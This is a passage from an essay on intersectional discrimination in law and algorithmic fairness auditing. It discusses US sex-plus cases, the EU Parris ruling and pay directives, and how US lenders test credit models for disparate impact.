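An auditor could also stop splitting groups where there is no social reason to expect a group to face distinct treatment. Wolters describes two legal proposals of this kind. Dagmar Schiek would organise discrimination law around a few "nodes", such as race, gender and disability, and their overlaps. Iyiola Solanke would ask whether society attaches a stigma to an attribute or combination. Both would shorten the list of groups and would probably have left out young married borrowers. A search of the data can supplement such a list, provided that the auditor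 corrects for the number of groups searched. None of these answers gives a natural point at which to stop splitting, but an auditor who publishes the stopping rule in advance can't choose it to hide a result.

### Sex-plus claims in the United States

US courts have moved away from the *DeGraffenreid* ruling. A federal appeals court held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) that Title VII protects Black women as such. An older line of cases allows claims based on sex plus a second characteristic. Law Week Colorado's *10th Circuit Says Title VII Allows “Sex-Plus-Age” Claims* traces this line to *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had different hiring policies for women and men with preschool-age children.

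Age was harder to combine with sex because a separate law covers it. According to the National Law Review, federal courts were mostly sceptical of sex-plus-age claims until *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming*. Affinity took over a Colorado casino in November 2012 and, according to the Tenth Circuit (2020), dismissed many of the employees two months later while advertising 59 open positions. Eight women and one man sued, all aged 40 or over. The women claimed discrimination based on sex and age together.

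The court ruled that Title VII allows such claims, drawing on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Bostock v. Clayton County*. Mondaq's *Age and sex plus discrimination claims against casino* explains that reasoning with the Supreme Court's example, in which an employer that fires only the female fans of the New York Yankees discriminates by sex, even though firing all the fans would not. Justia's *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020) reports that the court revived the women's Title VII claim about unequal effects but upheld the dismissal of their Title VII claim of intentional discrimination.

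To win, the women would have to show that they fared worse than older men, as the law firm NT Lakis notes. A sex gap among older workers would be enough, without evidence that age and sex interact. This comparison holds age constant and varies sex, so it can't show how older women fare compared with younger women, which is a question for the age discrimination law. The same limit applies when the second characteristic is parenthood, so a mother can complain that an employer treats fathers better, but not that it treats childless women better.

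A combined claim can be hard to prove even when courts allow it. In *McCreight v. AuburnBank* (2024), two long-serving bank employees claimed that their employer had fired them for being older women. The National Law Review reports that the bank dismissed them after a series of serious mistakes, and they lost on appeal.

### Parris and the new EU directives

The EU's highest court considered a combined claim in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer, belonged to a pension scheme that would pay a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the dates. Parris was born on 21 April 1946 and entered a civil partnership in the UK on his 63rd birthday, after about 30 years with his partner. Ireland did not recognise the partnership until 12 January 2011, less than two weeks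 after he retired. The rule therefore shut out one of four groups:

| Scheme members with | Over 60 by January 2011 | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| A partner of the other sex | Could have married in time | Could marry in time |
| A partner of the same sex | Could not qualify under Irish law | Could qualify |

Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, explains how the court rejected the claim. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the rule also affected heterosexual couples who married after 60, and no unlawful age discrimination, because EU law lets pension schemes set age limits. It then held that a rule can't discriminate on a combination of two grounds if it doesn't discriminate on either one alone. Thompsons' *Survivor pension* quotes the court as saying that the combination created "no new category of discrimination".

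Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had reached the opposite conclusion. She found discrimination on each ground separately and on the two together, and argued that a judgment could reflect real life only if the court analysed the grounds in combination.

Kanubala and Valera call *Parris* a clear example of discrimination that neither attribute would have caused alone. The table shows a strong interaction, but it also shows a gap for each attribute on its own. If 30% of the members with same-sex partners were over 60, the rule shut out 30% of that group and nobody with a partner of the other sex, so a check by sexual orientation would have shown a gap of 0.30. Parris lost because of how the court applied the legal tests to each ground, not because the disparity disappeared in an average.

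EU legislation has since begun to refer to intersectional discrimination. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to adopt into national law by June 2026, defines it as discrimination "based on a combination of sex and any other ground" that EU equality law protects. Two 2024 directives on national equality bodies, which assist victims of discrimination, also mention it. The pay directive's definition doesn't require the grounds to interact, so it could cover disadvantages that simply add up. Howard considers this an advantage of recognising combined claims, because courts would no longer have to decide which kind of disadvantage a case involved.

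The pay directive wouldn't have helped Parris, however, because it concerns pay discrimination in which sex is one of the grounds, and his claim combined age with sexual orientation. Howard argues that the court should revisit the judgment and read the older equality directives as covering all combinations of grounds. In an example from the article, an employer refuses to hire young women because they might have children, but hires young men and older women. The employer can answer an age claim by pointing to its young employees and a sex claim by pointing to its female employees.

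### What US lenders test in 2026

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, but usually one attribute at a time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this work. One engineer said that testing credit models for unequal effects mostly covered race and sex, although the law covers other attributes. Firms were "not very interested" in testing the rest because regulators accepted what they already did. Such testing would have missed the gaps in the Spanish model, which involve age, marital status and children.

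Lenders usually first remove inputs that could stand in for a protected characteristic, then compare results across groups, often estimating race from surnames and addresses. One lender compares the model's predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. The gap for young married borrowers might well pass that test, because they defaulted more often than older married borrowers.

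If a model fails, many firms look for a less discriminatory one that predicts about as well. Most of those interviewed said they mainly remove one input at a time and retrain. This could help some members of a group while harming others. Suppose removing an input raises the approval rate by 8 points for Black men and lowers it by 2 points for Black women. If the two groups are equally large, the rate for Black applicants rises by 3 points, and a lender that checks only race will count this as an improvement. A few firms search through thousands of candidate models, which would make it practical to compare subgroups too.

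Black and colleagues found that lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them regularly, and much less because they feared lawsuits. The recent federal retreat is especially important for that reason. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcement against disparate impact, the legal term for unequal effects without proof of intent. In July the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, its rule for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues note that this doesn't settle whether the act itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does.

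Lenders still face some legal risk, but less pressure from the examinations that had prompted most of their testing. One lawyer told the researchers that testing without a legal mandate can even increase a firm's legal risk. Federal policy is moving away from even single-attribute checks, while New York City's Local Law 144 requires rates for combinations of attributes in hiring tools.

### What a court case can prove

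A single case can prove that a form of reasoning fails, because if a court refuses to hear a combined claim, anyone with such a claim has no remedy. But cases can't show how often subgroups suffer hidden harm, since only people who know of a harm and can afford to sue end up in court. Crenshaw called her review of cases "cursory" and acknowledged that other courts had ruled differently.

Losing a case doesn't prove that there was no discrimination. The women at GM lost under a rule that protected seniority systems, Moore lost partly because of how the court counted qualified workers, and Parris lost partly because pension schemes may set age limits. None of the courts found that the group had fared as well as everyone else.

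Retellings of *DeGraffenreid* can also differ from the record. Crenshaw writes that GM hired no Black women before 1964, whereas the Eighth Circuit describes near-total exclusion until 1970. Wolters writes that twelve women sued and that the Supreme Court ruled for GM in 1979, but there were five, and the appeal ruling is from 1977. Such errors matter when someone cites the case as evidence of how large or common a hidden disparity is, but they don't affect Crenshaw's argument about legal categories, which would hold even if few people ever needed to bring a combined claim.
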